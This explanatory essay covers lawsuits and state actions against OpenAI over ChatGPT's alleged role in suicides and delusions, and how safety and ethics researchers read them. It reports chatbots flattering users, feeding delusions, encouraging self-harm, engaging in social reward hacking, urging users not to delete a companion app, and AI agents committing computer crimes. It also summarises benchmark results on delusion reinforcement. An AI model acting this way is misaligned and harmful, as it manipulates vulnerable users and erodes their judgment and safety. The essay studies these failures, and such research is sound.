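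The parties disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and strict liability would not apply to a service. In Garcia's case, a federal judge in Florida had treated Character.AI's app as a product for claims about its design. California courts have not settled the question for social media. One state judge dismissed a design claim because Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal judge in the state considered each feature separately.

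OpenAI may also invoke free speech or Section 230, which shields online services from liability for content that other people provide. The Section 230 defence looks weak for a chatbot. Law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal that the law does not apply because OpenAI is itself the publisher of what ChatGPT writes.

Plaintiffs face a harder problem in proving a defect in a system that nobody fully understands. The National Law Review cites Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers cannot explain precisely why a model chooses some words over others. Plaintiffs in a design case often have to identify a safer alternative, which is difficult if no particular line of code produced the harm. Yet the April update suggests that they can prove a defect without explaining every word. OpenAI could compare two versions of GPT-4o, see that one was more sycophantic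 and restore the other within about a day. Plaintiffs could similarly compare GPT-4o with a version trained with different rewards, if they obtain the training records.

On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reported that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### The newer family suits

Tech Justice Law and other firms brought another group of suits in October 2026, which contain the most explicit claims of manipulation. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father counted the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" 32 times in three sessions. The suit also alleges that when Mathias later asked whether he should kill himself,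 the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone.

The word count is weak evidence, because the San Francisco Focal reports that the conversations changed after Mathias mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, and a chatbot discussing Stoicism would naturally use such words. The alleged response to his question about suicide is much more serious, and it would be a safety failure whether or not it was meant to keep him talking. He had that conversation in late March, after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so his case may test whether the alleged defects outlasted the model at the centre of the earlier suits.

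The other plaintiffs include Mariah Hill, who wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Garrett Works, who wanted a reliable source of information. Both allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which they are recovering. Their lawyers say OpenAI designs its models to exploit such vulnerabilities and keep users in conversation. Williams and colleagues had shown that training on user feedback could produce this behavior without anyone designing it, so the behavior alone would not prove that OpenAI intended it.

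Many suits against OpenAI have little to do with manipulation:

- Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and did not tell the police, according to Michigan Public (2026). They add that ChatGPT failed to challenge her. Edelson PC (2026), which has published its own account of the complaints, notes that OpenAI has acknowledged not alerting the police and that Altman apologised.
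- A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.
- A college student's family blames ChatGPT's advice on combining drugs for his overdose, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).
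- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that the chatbot drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

Counting all these suits together would exaggerate how many people say that ChatGPT manipulated them. Bad medical advice can kill someone who has no attachment to a chatbot, and a company's staff decide whether to call the police. Sycophancy may still connect some of the suits, since a chatbot trained to please may be slow to contradict a gunman or refuse a patient.

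Google has also been sued over its general assistant, Gemini. In a 2026 lawsuit, a father alleged that the chatbot had drawn his adult son into a fatal delusion.

### Nine states

Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Attorney General also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable for allegedly reckless and wilful conduct.

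Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states' main claim is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not.

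The states list harms ranging from suicide, violence and delusions to dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, as a proposed class action had done the day before. The states cite AI agents that committed computer crimes as well, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of such agents.

As one part of their case, the states argue that OpenAI worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency, citing some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion. They may not need to prove this to win, because a false promise of safety can be deceptive even if the danger came from careless testing.

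OpenAI's accounts of the April update support only part of the manipulation claim. They confirm that the company rewarded user approval and got a model that pleased people in harmful ways, but they also describe this result as unintended and reversed within days. To show deliberate manipulation, the states would need other evidence, such as records showing that staff knew GPT-4o was making people dependent and kept it that way because those people used it more.

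## How safety researchers came to use the cases as alignment evidence

The plaintiffs suing OpenAI treat ChatGPT's flattery as a product defect. During 2025, AI safety researchers began to cite the same behaviour as evidence that developers cannot reliably control what a model learns in training. Some also argued that it shows why far more capable AI would be dangerous.

### Reward hacking through relationships

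In February 2025, before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel et al., 2025) connected companion chatbots to reward hacking, an old problem in AI safety in which a system raises its reward in a way its developers did not intend. In the standard example, a cleaning robot rewarded for clearing up mess learns to knock over vases. The paper uses the term "social reward hacking" for the equivalent in a relationship, where an AI uses flattery, affection or other social cues to win longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being.

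Alignment methods usually assume that people's goals are fixed before the AI starts learning them. But a chatbot that someone talks to every day can change what she wants and how she judges its answers. Socioaffective alignment means aligning a system while taking this mutual influence into account. Earlier work on recommender systems had raised the same problem. Kirk and colleagues add that people may want to please a companion or feel indebted to it, which gives it more influence than a news feed has.

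Safety researchers also compare clingy companions with failures of corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify or shut down an AI system without it resisting. Replika companions have tried to talk users out of deleting the app. The comparison is loose, because the user can still delete the app, whereas safety researchers mostly worry about systems that could prevent a shutdown. But users' attachment can make a system hard to withdraw even without any plan or resistance on its part. OpenAI, for example, brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 because users protested.

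### AI psychosis and its prevalence

From spring 2025, newspapers and forums carried many accounts of "AI psychosis". Some users believed they had a messianic mission, and others believed they had woken a conscious being inside ChatGPT. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "AI delusions" because psychosis usually also involves other symptoms, such as hallucinations or disorganised thought.

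In *On “ChatGPT Psychosis” and LLM Sycophancy*, a widely discussed forum post from July, Pressman (2025) thought the coverage looked like a moral panic. ChatGPT had about 122 million daily users by the estimate he used, so some people would coincidentally have a first psychotic episode soon after they started using it. But he considered the sycophancy real and attributed it to training on human approval, a problem alignment researchers had predicted before modern language models existed.

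Pressman thought developers should instead use methods such as constitutional AI, which judges a model's answers against written principles. One commenter objected that OpenAI already did something similar and still had the problem. Others replied that OpenAI had used that method on its reasoning models but not on GPT-4o, the model behind most of the reports.

In the post *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to estimate how common AI psychosis was by surveying 4,156 readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He asked the readers, who did not know the subject in advance, whether they or any of their relatives, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of it. He assumed that each respondent was answering for about 150 people, so the survey covered 623,400 people. It found 77 cases, or about 1 in 8,000. Alexander rounded this to 1 in 10,000 and treated it as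 a yearly rate because chatbots had been popular for about a year. To check the method, he asked the same question about identical twins and people called Michael, and his estimates came within about 0.1 percentage points of the known rates.

He could classify 60 of the cases from respondents' descriptions:

- 19 people already had a psychotic illness.
- 19 had other major risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories.
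- 16 had no known risk factors and had picked up strange beliefs, but otherwise lived normally.
- 6 had no known risk factors and had become fully psychotic.

Counting only the last group gives a strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year. Six cases described by acquaintances are weak evidence for it, since an acquaintance may not know about an earlier illness, or about the psychosis at all. If the estimate is roughly right, the effect would be very hard to detect in health statistics. About 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives, or roughly 1 in 2,000 people a year, and the strict estimate would raise that rate by only 2%. Among 800 million users, the estimate would still mean 8,000 additional cases a year.

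A chatbot may still have harmed someone who was already ill. Alexander compares these cases to *folie à deux*, in which someone with almost no other company comes to share a psychotic person's delusion. He suggests that an isolated user and a chatbot can pass an odd idea back and forth until both express it with complete confidence. The excitement and loss of sleep may then bring on a full episode in someone prone to one. Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist quoted in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, also calls the cases rare and more likely among people with existing problems. He says others can be affected too, typically after using a chatbot for hours on end and neglecting company, sleep or even food.

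### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have long argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would probably cause human extinction. They published a book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. That month Soares said in an interview that Adam Raine's death showed the beginnings of a problem that would be catastrophic in more intelligent systems. An online supplement to the book, *AI-Induced Psychosis*, gives the reasoning, which has four premises:

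1. Developers did not want their chatbots to feed users' delusions.
2. The chatbots can explain that feeding delusions is wrong and describe how to avoid it.
3. They feed delusions anyway.
4. They kept doing so for months while developers tried to stop them.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training gives AI systems drives that only loosely match what their developers intended. In a weak system the mismatch does limited damage, and developers can hide much of it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be disastrous in a superintelligence.

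Their argument depends on the gap between what developers intended and what the chatbots did, regardless of how much harm resulted. They reject the argument that small harms now imply larger ones later, and they grant that chatbots also do a lot of good. To answer the objection that many users were already ill, they imagine a man, John, who agrees that flattering people on the verge of psychosis is dangerous but often tells such people that they are geniuses. They argue that nobody should give John great power, even if all his friends would have become ill without him.

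Alexander's estimate of how many people became ill therefore does little to weaken the argument, which depends on how often a chatbot behaves like John when it talks to someone at risk.

### What developers wanted

OpenAI described the sycophancy of its April 2025 update as unintended and withdrew the update within days, which supports the premise that developers did not want this behaviour. Other examples fit the premise less well. *Healthy AI relationships as a microcosm*, a forum post, mentions a companion that Elon Musk's company xAI instructed to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", so its jealousy was what the developer had asked for. The post argues that even encouraging delusions is in one sense a success for alignment, because it seems to be a by-product of training models to be enthusiastic and friendly, which people want.

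Critics of the companies also object that the companies wanted the engagement such behaviour brings. Neither objection defeats the narrower premise that OpenAI wanted a chatbot people liked, but not one that praised people for stopping their psychiatric medication. Yudkowsky and Soares need only this premise, because they argue that training for one thing produced another.

### Whether the chatbot knows better

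The supplement cites the case of Allan Brooks, who later sued OpenAI, as evidence that chatbots support delusions even though they can recognize them. ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. He escaped the delusion partly by describing it to a second chatbot, which quickly identified the claims as baseless. But when *New York Times* journalists tested whether the second chatbot could also come to support such a delusion, it did.

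Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, then studied Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, which ran to over a million words. Nolan (2025) reports that the study shows how quickly such delusions can take hold. When Adler ran OpenAI's own safety tools on the conversation, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages, so OpenAI had software that could recognise the behaviour while its chatbot was producing it.

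Neither finding shows that the chatbot understood what it was doing to Brooks. A program that reads the conversation fresh has an easier task than a model that is thousands of messages into it. By then the conversation reads like the story of an unrecognised genius, and a model trained to continue text may simply continue it. The model can know about delusions in general without applying that knowledge to the user it is talking to. John, by contrast, knows what he is doing to his friends. The supplement's claim that the AI "just doesn't care" assumes that the chatbot recognises the danger and ignores it.

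One experiment helps to separate these explanations. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) wrote eight stories about a user whose delusions grow over 12 messages, and tested eight models on two versions of each. In the explicit version, the user openly stated the delusion and the harmful plan. In the implicit version, the user disguised the same plan as a reasonable request. The models confirmed delusions and assisted with harmful plans significantly more often in the implicit versions, and recommended help less often. If the models had recognised the danger and disregarded it, we would expect a smaller difference between the versions. Failure to recognise danger therefore probably explains part of the behaviour, but not all of it, because some models also did badly when the user was explicit.

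### Tests with simulated users

The same experiment measured how much models differed. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (best) to 2 for confirming the delusion and for enabling harm. It also counted how many of the last six replies in each conversation advised the user to seek help.

| Model | Confirming delusions | Enabling harm | Replies advising help (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 4.6 |
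| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.7 |

In about 40% of all conversations, the model never advised the user to seek help. The average score for confirming delusions was 0.91, where 1 means that the model neither confirmed nor challenged the delusion. Au Yeung and colleagues nonetheless call this a strong tendency to perpetuate delusions. The differences between models are more striking than the average.

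Tim Hua, a safety researcher, had posted a similar test in August 2025. He used Grok-4 to play nine people whose mental state worsened over 12 messages, such as a recently divorced data analyst who came to believe that prime numbers predict the future. Grok-4 also graded the replies of 11 models. DeepSeek-V3 did worst, and in one conversation it encouraged a user who announced a plan likely to kill him. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o, and Kimi K2 did not go along with the delusions at all.

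*AI Craziness Notes*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces part of the debate that followed. Hua had graded some replies against a therapy manual, which recommends gentle questions over confrontation. Yudkowsky praised the work but objected to this standard. He did not want developers to train a powerful model to steer people away from bad ideas without offending them, and said he would rather it blurted out that the user was wrong. A model that scored well on the manual's criteria would have learned a skill also useful for manipulation. Users might like a blunt model less, though, and Mowshowitz wondered how far companies could go in withholding what users think they want.

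The AI researcher Sam Paech created a third test, Spiral-Bench. In the test, Kimi K2 plays an impressionable "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. The Decoder reported that in 2025 GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored above 86 for safety, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4.

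Claude Sonnet 4 did well in Hua's test and badly in Spiral-Bench. Hua guessed that the simulated users explained the difference. The users in his test had lost jobs or marriages and were plainly in distress, while those in Spiral-Bench resembled amateur theorists on the internet. Spiral-Bench also automatically counts claims that AI is conscious as harmful or delusional, which Mowshowitz considers too broad. A model's score in one of these tests is therefore a poor guide to how it treats other kinds of users.

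The tests support the premise that chatbots feed delusions, at least for many 2025 models. They cannot show that a chatbot causes delusions, because Hua told his simulated users to get worse no matter what the chatbot replied. They also weaken the suggestion that training inevitably makes chatbots feed delusions, because some models mostly avoided doing so.

### Conversations with real users

Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample themselves. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some sign of sycophancy, and 21% implied that the chatbot was sentient. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in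 about 10%.

Conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Affection may keep people talking, but people who were already absorbed may also have been more likely to express love. The study had no comparison group of unharmed users. It also counted summarising what the user had just said as sycophancy, which good therapists do, so the 70% figure for sycophancy may not be unusual. The evidence about crises is stronger, because a chatbot that encourages self-harm is failing regardless of how chatbots respond to unharmed users.

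Anthropic studied a far larger and more ordinary sample. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The study looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead a user to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values.

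Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, for instance when Claude confirmed a delusion. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

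The rates are approximate. The classifier's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale that standard allows a lot of error. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they would have missed anyone whose beliefs changed over many conversations or who never mentioned the consequences.

The finding most relevant to alignment comes from a separate sample of conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values received a lower share, probably because many of these users expressed regret. Training on such ratings would therefore discourage only the harms that users notice, and would encourage the rest. Williams and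 colleagues had demonstrated this incentive with simulated users, and these ratings show it with real ones.

### A mathematical model of a delusional spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether sycophancy could produce false certainty in someone who reasons well. They modelled a user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

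1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two relevant facts.
3. The chatbot makes one claim. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, whether or not it is true.
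4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should change a rational person's mind.

The Greek letter π stands for the share of replies that are sycophantic. At first, the user assumes that every reply is impartial.

Suppose vaccines are safe. In the simulations, each fact then has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing towards danger. If vaccines were dangerous, the chances would be reversed. The user starts out undecided, and each report of danger multiplies her odds on danger by 1.5, because such a report is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous.

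| Reports of danger, minus reports of safety | Odds on danger | Belief that vaccines are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false belief within 100 rounds. With an impartial chatbot, this happens in fewer than 1% of conversations, because most reports indicate safety. A sycophantic chatbot's reports depend on what the user has just said. A few early reports of danger make the user more likely to voice that fear, which the chatbot then confirms.

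The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π, the share of replies that were sycophantic. Catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half the simulated users spiralled. A chatbot that made random claims did less damage than a sycophantic one at every value of π, so false information alone does not explain the result.

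They then tested two remedies. The first was to make the chatbot truthful, so that when it was being sycophantic it could only choose between the two real facts. This reduced spirals but did not eliminate them. At least one of the two facts points towards danger 64% of the time, so a truthful but always sycophantic chatbot can confirm the user's fear in 64% of the rounds in which she voices it, compared with 40% for an impartial one. When she says that vaccines are safe, it reports danger only 16% of the time. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the danger, most of the reports she hears will therefore support it, although all of them are true.

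The second remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so she estimated π as she went along. Spirals became far rarer, at around 1% of conversations, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5 they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5 they declined, because constant flattery is easy to detect. When the researchers combined the remedies, truthful sycophants misled warned users more often than lying ones did, probably because selective truth is harder to notice.

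The model shows that sycophancy can lead to delusion even if the user isn't foolish and the chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything. But the phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the title is a slight overstatement, because the high rates of delusion occur among users who wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. For a reasoner with correct assumptions, probability theory limits the average risk of becoming 99% sure of something false to about 1%, close to the rate in the simulations.

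The result also depends on how likely the user thinks the false belief is at the start. An undecided user voices it half the time. Someone who gave it a probability of 1 in 1,000 would hardly ever voice it, so the chatbot would hardly ever confirm it, and she would need 29 more reports for it than against it to become 99% sure. The model therefore explains how someone who half believes something becomes certain of it better than how a settled person comes to believe she is a prophet. It also leaves out friends, doctors and newspapers, which fits Pierre's observation that cases typically involve people who have withdrawn from human company.

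### Whether developers can fix it

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their supplement in August 2025, four months after the GPT-4o update. They cited continued reports of sycophancy and psychosis as evidence that the problem had persisted after OpenAI rewrote the model's instructions and promised better training. They also cited OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5, which reported that in tests using prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. OpenAI achieved this by using examples that would normally lead the model to agree too much and training it not to.

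In the same announcement, OpenAI said that reducing sycophancy can also reduce user satisfaction. The problem may therefore also persist because a company knows how to make its chatbot less flattering but hesitates to do so, since customers would like it less. That would be a failure of incentives more than of control, and we can't tell which failure is responsible just from the fact that the problem persists.

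Outside tests confirm the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 but show its limits. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) audited both models through the chat interface and the API, the connection software developers use. They found substantial levels of harmful behaviour even in updated models. When they tested the same API endpoint again two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. A good score can therefore become outdated without any public sign that the model has changed.

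Anthropic's 2026 study also tested the reward itself, which outsiders cannot usually do. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 generate 3,600 test conversations that invited disempowering answers, for instance by asking what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to produce such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond to each one 32 times. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then chose the best response. Giving it more responses to choose from barely changed how often its choice was disempowering. This reward model did not push Claude towards disempowering answers, as raw user ratings might, but it gave little protection against them.

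Developers could also overcorrect. A model that never changed its answer would pass a crude sycophancy test but be useless to someone who had spotted a real mistake. *SycoBench-600* (2026) tested seven assistants on 600 multiple-choice questions, with a simulated user who expressed doubt, cited an authority or suggested a wrong answer. It also checked whether the assistants accepted valid corrections. Their resistance to pressure varied widely, and those willing to change an answer did not necessarily do so for good reasons. Multiple-choice questions also reveal little about how an assistant would behave in a conversation that drifts into delusion over several weeks.

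Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that companies would probably find patches for AI psychosis and might mostly solve it, but that the underlying cause would produce other strange behaviour. The improvement since 2025 does not refute their theory. But if the theory fits both failure and success in fixing the problem, four months of failure is only weak evidence for it. Evidence about other behaviours would be a better test, especially if suppressing flattery in one setting made it reappear in another.

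### From flattery to superintelligence

The cases are good evidence for the modest claim that training for approval can produce behaviour the developer does not want and ordinary tests miss. Extending the argument to superintelligence also requires that the behaviour come from something like a drive, which would persist and become more dangerous as the system grew more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that chatbots are not strategic about causing psychosis. ChatGPT does not, for instance, persuade a wealthy user to pay vulnerable people to talk to it. Chandra and colleagues' simulated chatbot has no aim beyond validating the latest message, yet it produces delusions. Sycophancy could likewise be a habit rather than a drive, and better training might remove it.

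The supplement also argues that the behaviour is too strange for a system with humanlike values, so developers cannot hope that a model trained on human writing will turn out kind. This is one of its weaker points, because people also flatter others into disaster. Chandra and colleagues mention King Lear, and Mowshowitz repeats a comparison with officials who told Mao what he wanted to hear before the famine of the Great Leap Forward. The parallel suggests that people and models learn the same fault from similar incentives, which is not reassuring about powerful AI but makes the fault seem less alien.

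Some safety researchers see a danger that requires no drive. Adele Lopez, whose post Mowshowitz summarises, described chatbot personas that convinced users to set up forums, campaign for AI rights and help similar personas to "awaken". Most of these users were not psychotic. Personas that happen to make people spread them become more common, as chain letters do, and their text may end up in later models' training data. Lopez thought the pattern was fading by autumn 2025, as the claims grew more absurd and GPT-5 largely replaced GPT-4o.

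Anthropic's researchers connect their findings to gradual disempowerment, a scenario in which people lose influence over the economy and culture as AI takes over more of the work. They suggest this could begin with people who work alongside AI and let it make their judgments for them. If such teams outcompete people working alone, more and more of what society produces could reflect values that nobody holds. This scenario requires fewer assumptions than Yudkowsky and Soares's, because the AI doesn't have to want anything. But the study examined single conversations. It found evidence that users hand over judgment in some of them, which does not show that they lose the ability or the will to judge for themselves.

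## The ethics reading and the dispute over who is manipulating

When a chatbot pressures a lonely user to keep chatting, safety researchers look for the fault in its training, while researchers in the AI ethics tradition look at the company. They argue that the company is the manipulator and the chatbot is its tool, because companies decided to make chatbots seem human and to earn money from how much people use them. Some also say that calling models "misaligned" helps companies escape blame.

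### Care that nobody feels

MIT professor Sherry Turkle has written about people's relationships with computers since the 1980s. She told Laine Perfas (2026), in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, that robotic toys such as Tamagotchis and Furbies showed how ready people were to love a thing they had looked after. Chatbots also call themselves "I", which Turkle calls the "original sin of chatbots" because nobody is there to care what happens to the user once the conversation ends.

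Turkle blames chatbot makers for the pretence of empathy. After the death of Sewell Setzer, whose mother sued Character.AI, she and Pataranutaporn wrote in *A 14-Year-Old Boy Killed Himself to Get Closer to a Chatbot* that the creators of chatbots encourage people to believe the products feel empathy and even love. Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024) reported an earlier talk in which she described simulated empathy as a way to keep users happily engaged.

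In her 2026 book *Artificial Intimacy*, Turkle also claims that in case after case "the chatbots optimized for empathy and engagement did the most harm" (quoted in Cooperman's 2026 essay about the book, which has the same title). Cases alone can't establish this, because people confide in chatbots that seem to care, so such chatbots will turn up in many tragedies whether or not they contributed. In the British trial that assigned warmth at random, warmer chatbots made people more attached but left their average emotional health unchanged.

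The charge of deception doesn't require evidence of harm. A message claiming that the chatbot missed its user is false even if she comes to no harm, though it is less clear that the message deceives her. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (2026) finds no verdict in the ethics literature for or against human-like design as such. Much depends on whether the company discloses what might mislead people, and whether users knowingly take part in make-believe. For example, a woman who sets up a vampire boyfriend on a role-play app probably knows that he is fictional.

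But knowing may not protect her. In After Babel's *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, Turkle describes how, at a reunion, she told ChatGPT about her stress in front of old classmates. Its sympathetic reply took her aback, although she had thought she was prepared to resist it. She then warned the classmates about chatbots, and over the following days they asked her to help them install ChatGPT.

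### The imagined speaker

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, explain why fluent text has this effect. To understand a remark, a listener works out what the speaker believes and wants. Readers form a similar picture of writers they have never met. They do this even when a language model produced the text, and so they supply the meaning and intention themselves. Bender and colleagues call such a model a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches words together according to how words usually combine, without reference to what they mean.

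If that is right, a chatbot has no intentions, so it cannot manipulate anyone in the sense that requires intent. Any manipulator has to be a person or an organisation. Bender and colleagues worry that nobody will accept that role, because a model's text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it.

Part of their argument is weaker now. They wrote, when GPT-3 was current, that generated text rests on no model of the reader's state of mind. Williams and colleagues later trained a small chatbot that learned to tell vulnerable users from others by what they wrote, which is at least a working substitute for such a model. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post critical of the phrase, reports that Margaret Mitchell, one of the 2021 paper's authors, does not apply the phrase to whole AI systems and now defends it partly as a guard against treating AI as human. The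 demand for accountability still holds, because a company decides to deploy a chatbot and profits from it, however much the chatbot can represent about its users.

### Trust as a route to influence

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) links human-like design to manipulation. People tend to credit a human-like chatbot with empathy and a stable identity, so they trust it more and tell it more. A company could use what they tell it to build addictive products. The chatbot could also steer the conversation, without the user noticing, towards subjects that draw out more secrets.

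In one study that Weidinger and colleagues cite, people revealed more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. In another, people responded more socially to human-like chatbots even though they knew they were talking to programs. This supports Turkle's suspicion that an "I am an AI" label will not undo the effect of the design.

Much of this was a forecast in 2021, but more recent papers describe existing products. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) lists ordinary features, such as remembering earlier exchanges and addressing the user warmly, and calls the resulting sense of a relationship "a product of design". The harm comes from how a long series of exchanges affects a user's beliefs and attachments, even though none of these features deceives anyone by itself.

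That moves attention from single replies to the product, where the company's role is easier to see. A model may produce one jealous sentence by chance, but someone has to decide to build the memory that lets it return to the subject for months.

### Whether talk of misalignment excuses companies

Weidinger and colleagues also warned of an "accountability shift", in which people who see intentions in a chatbot hold it responsible and lose sight of its developer. In 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in AI development, the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* directed a similar warning at people who feared powerful future AI. The statement, from Timnit Gebru's research institute DAIR, replied that present harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Axbom (2023) reposted a passage from it that ends, "Accountability properly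 lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

Others have made the charge more bluntly. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He writes that AI companies instead flood the debate with potential future risks. Fortune (2026) objects to reports of AI agents "going rogue", arguing that if people think the agents act on their own, "human responsibility for what is being built dissipates". The article also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who says such language makes AI harder to control, a complaint a safety researcher could share.

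The charge would be most serious if companies used misalignment as a defence, but in the best-documented lawsuits they have mostly argued something else. OpenAI pointed to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts and his breach of its terms, and Character.AI relied mainly on free speech. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* describes something closer to such a defence when it accuses OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of deflecting blame onto users. He had presented the company's earlier restrictions as a burden on the many users without mental health problems.

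Calling a behaviour unintended might not help a company much in court. Strict liability doesn't depend on intent, and negligence depends partly on what the company could foresee. Knox and colleagues report that makers of earlier products have successfully argued that they could not foresee a suicide or a crime. That argument is harder to make when published research has warned that training on user approval can produce manipulation. The safety literature may therefore help families suing these companies, although critics accuse it of protecting the companies.

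The critics have a better case outside court. Someone who reads that ChatGPT "became" sycophantic may not think to ask who approved the update. Freire and colleagues point out that even a sentence beginning "ChatGPT says" presents the program as an agent. Careful wording can avoid most of this problem without giving up the idea of misalignment. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines misalignment to include departures from users' intentions as well as developers', so a company cannot clear itself by showing that its product worked as planned.

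### Choosing a reward without choosing the tactic

Safety researchers can also reply that the ethics account conflates choosing a reward with choosing everything a model learns to do to earn it, which the company may not have foreseen. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, describes how companies reward some outputs and penalise others in the hope that the model will generalise the values they intended, and adds that "there is no guarantee".

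In the ethics literature, Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which two programs negotiating with each other in ordinary language learned to deceive "without any explicit human design", because deception helped them reach their goals.

A sales manager who pays her staff by commission may later learn that some of them lie to customers, though she never told them to. Most people would still hold her responsible for a scheme that rewarded lying, and more so if she kept it after the first complaints. A chatbot company is in a similar position, except that it can't share the blame, because its "salesman" is a program that nobody can punish. The safety reply therefore answers only the accusation that the company designed the tactic. Most safety researchers would not want to use it against the accusation that the company was careless.

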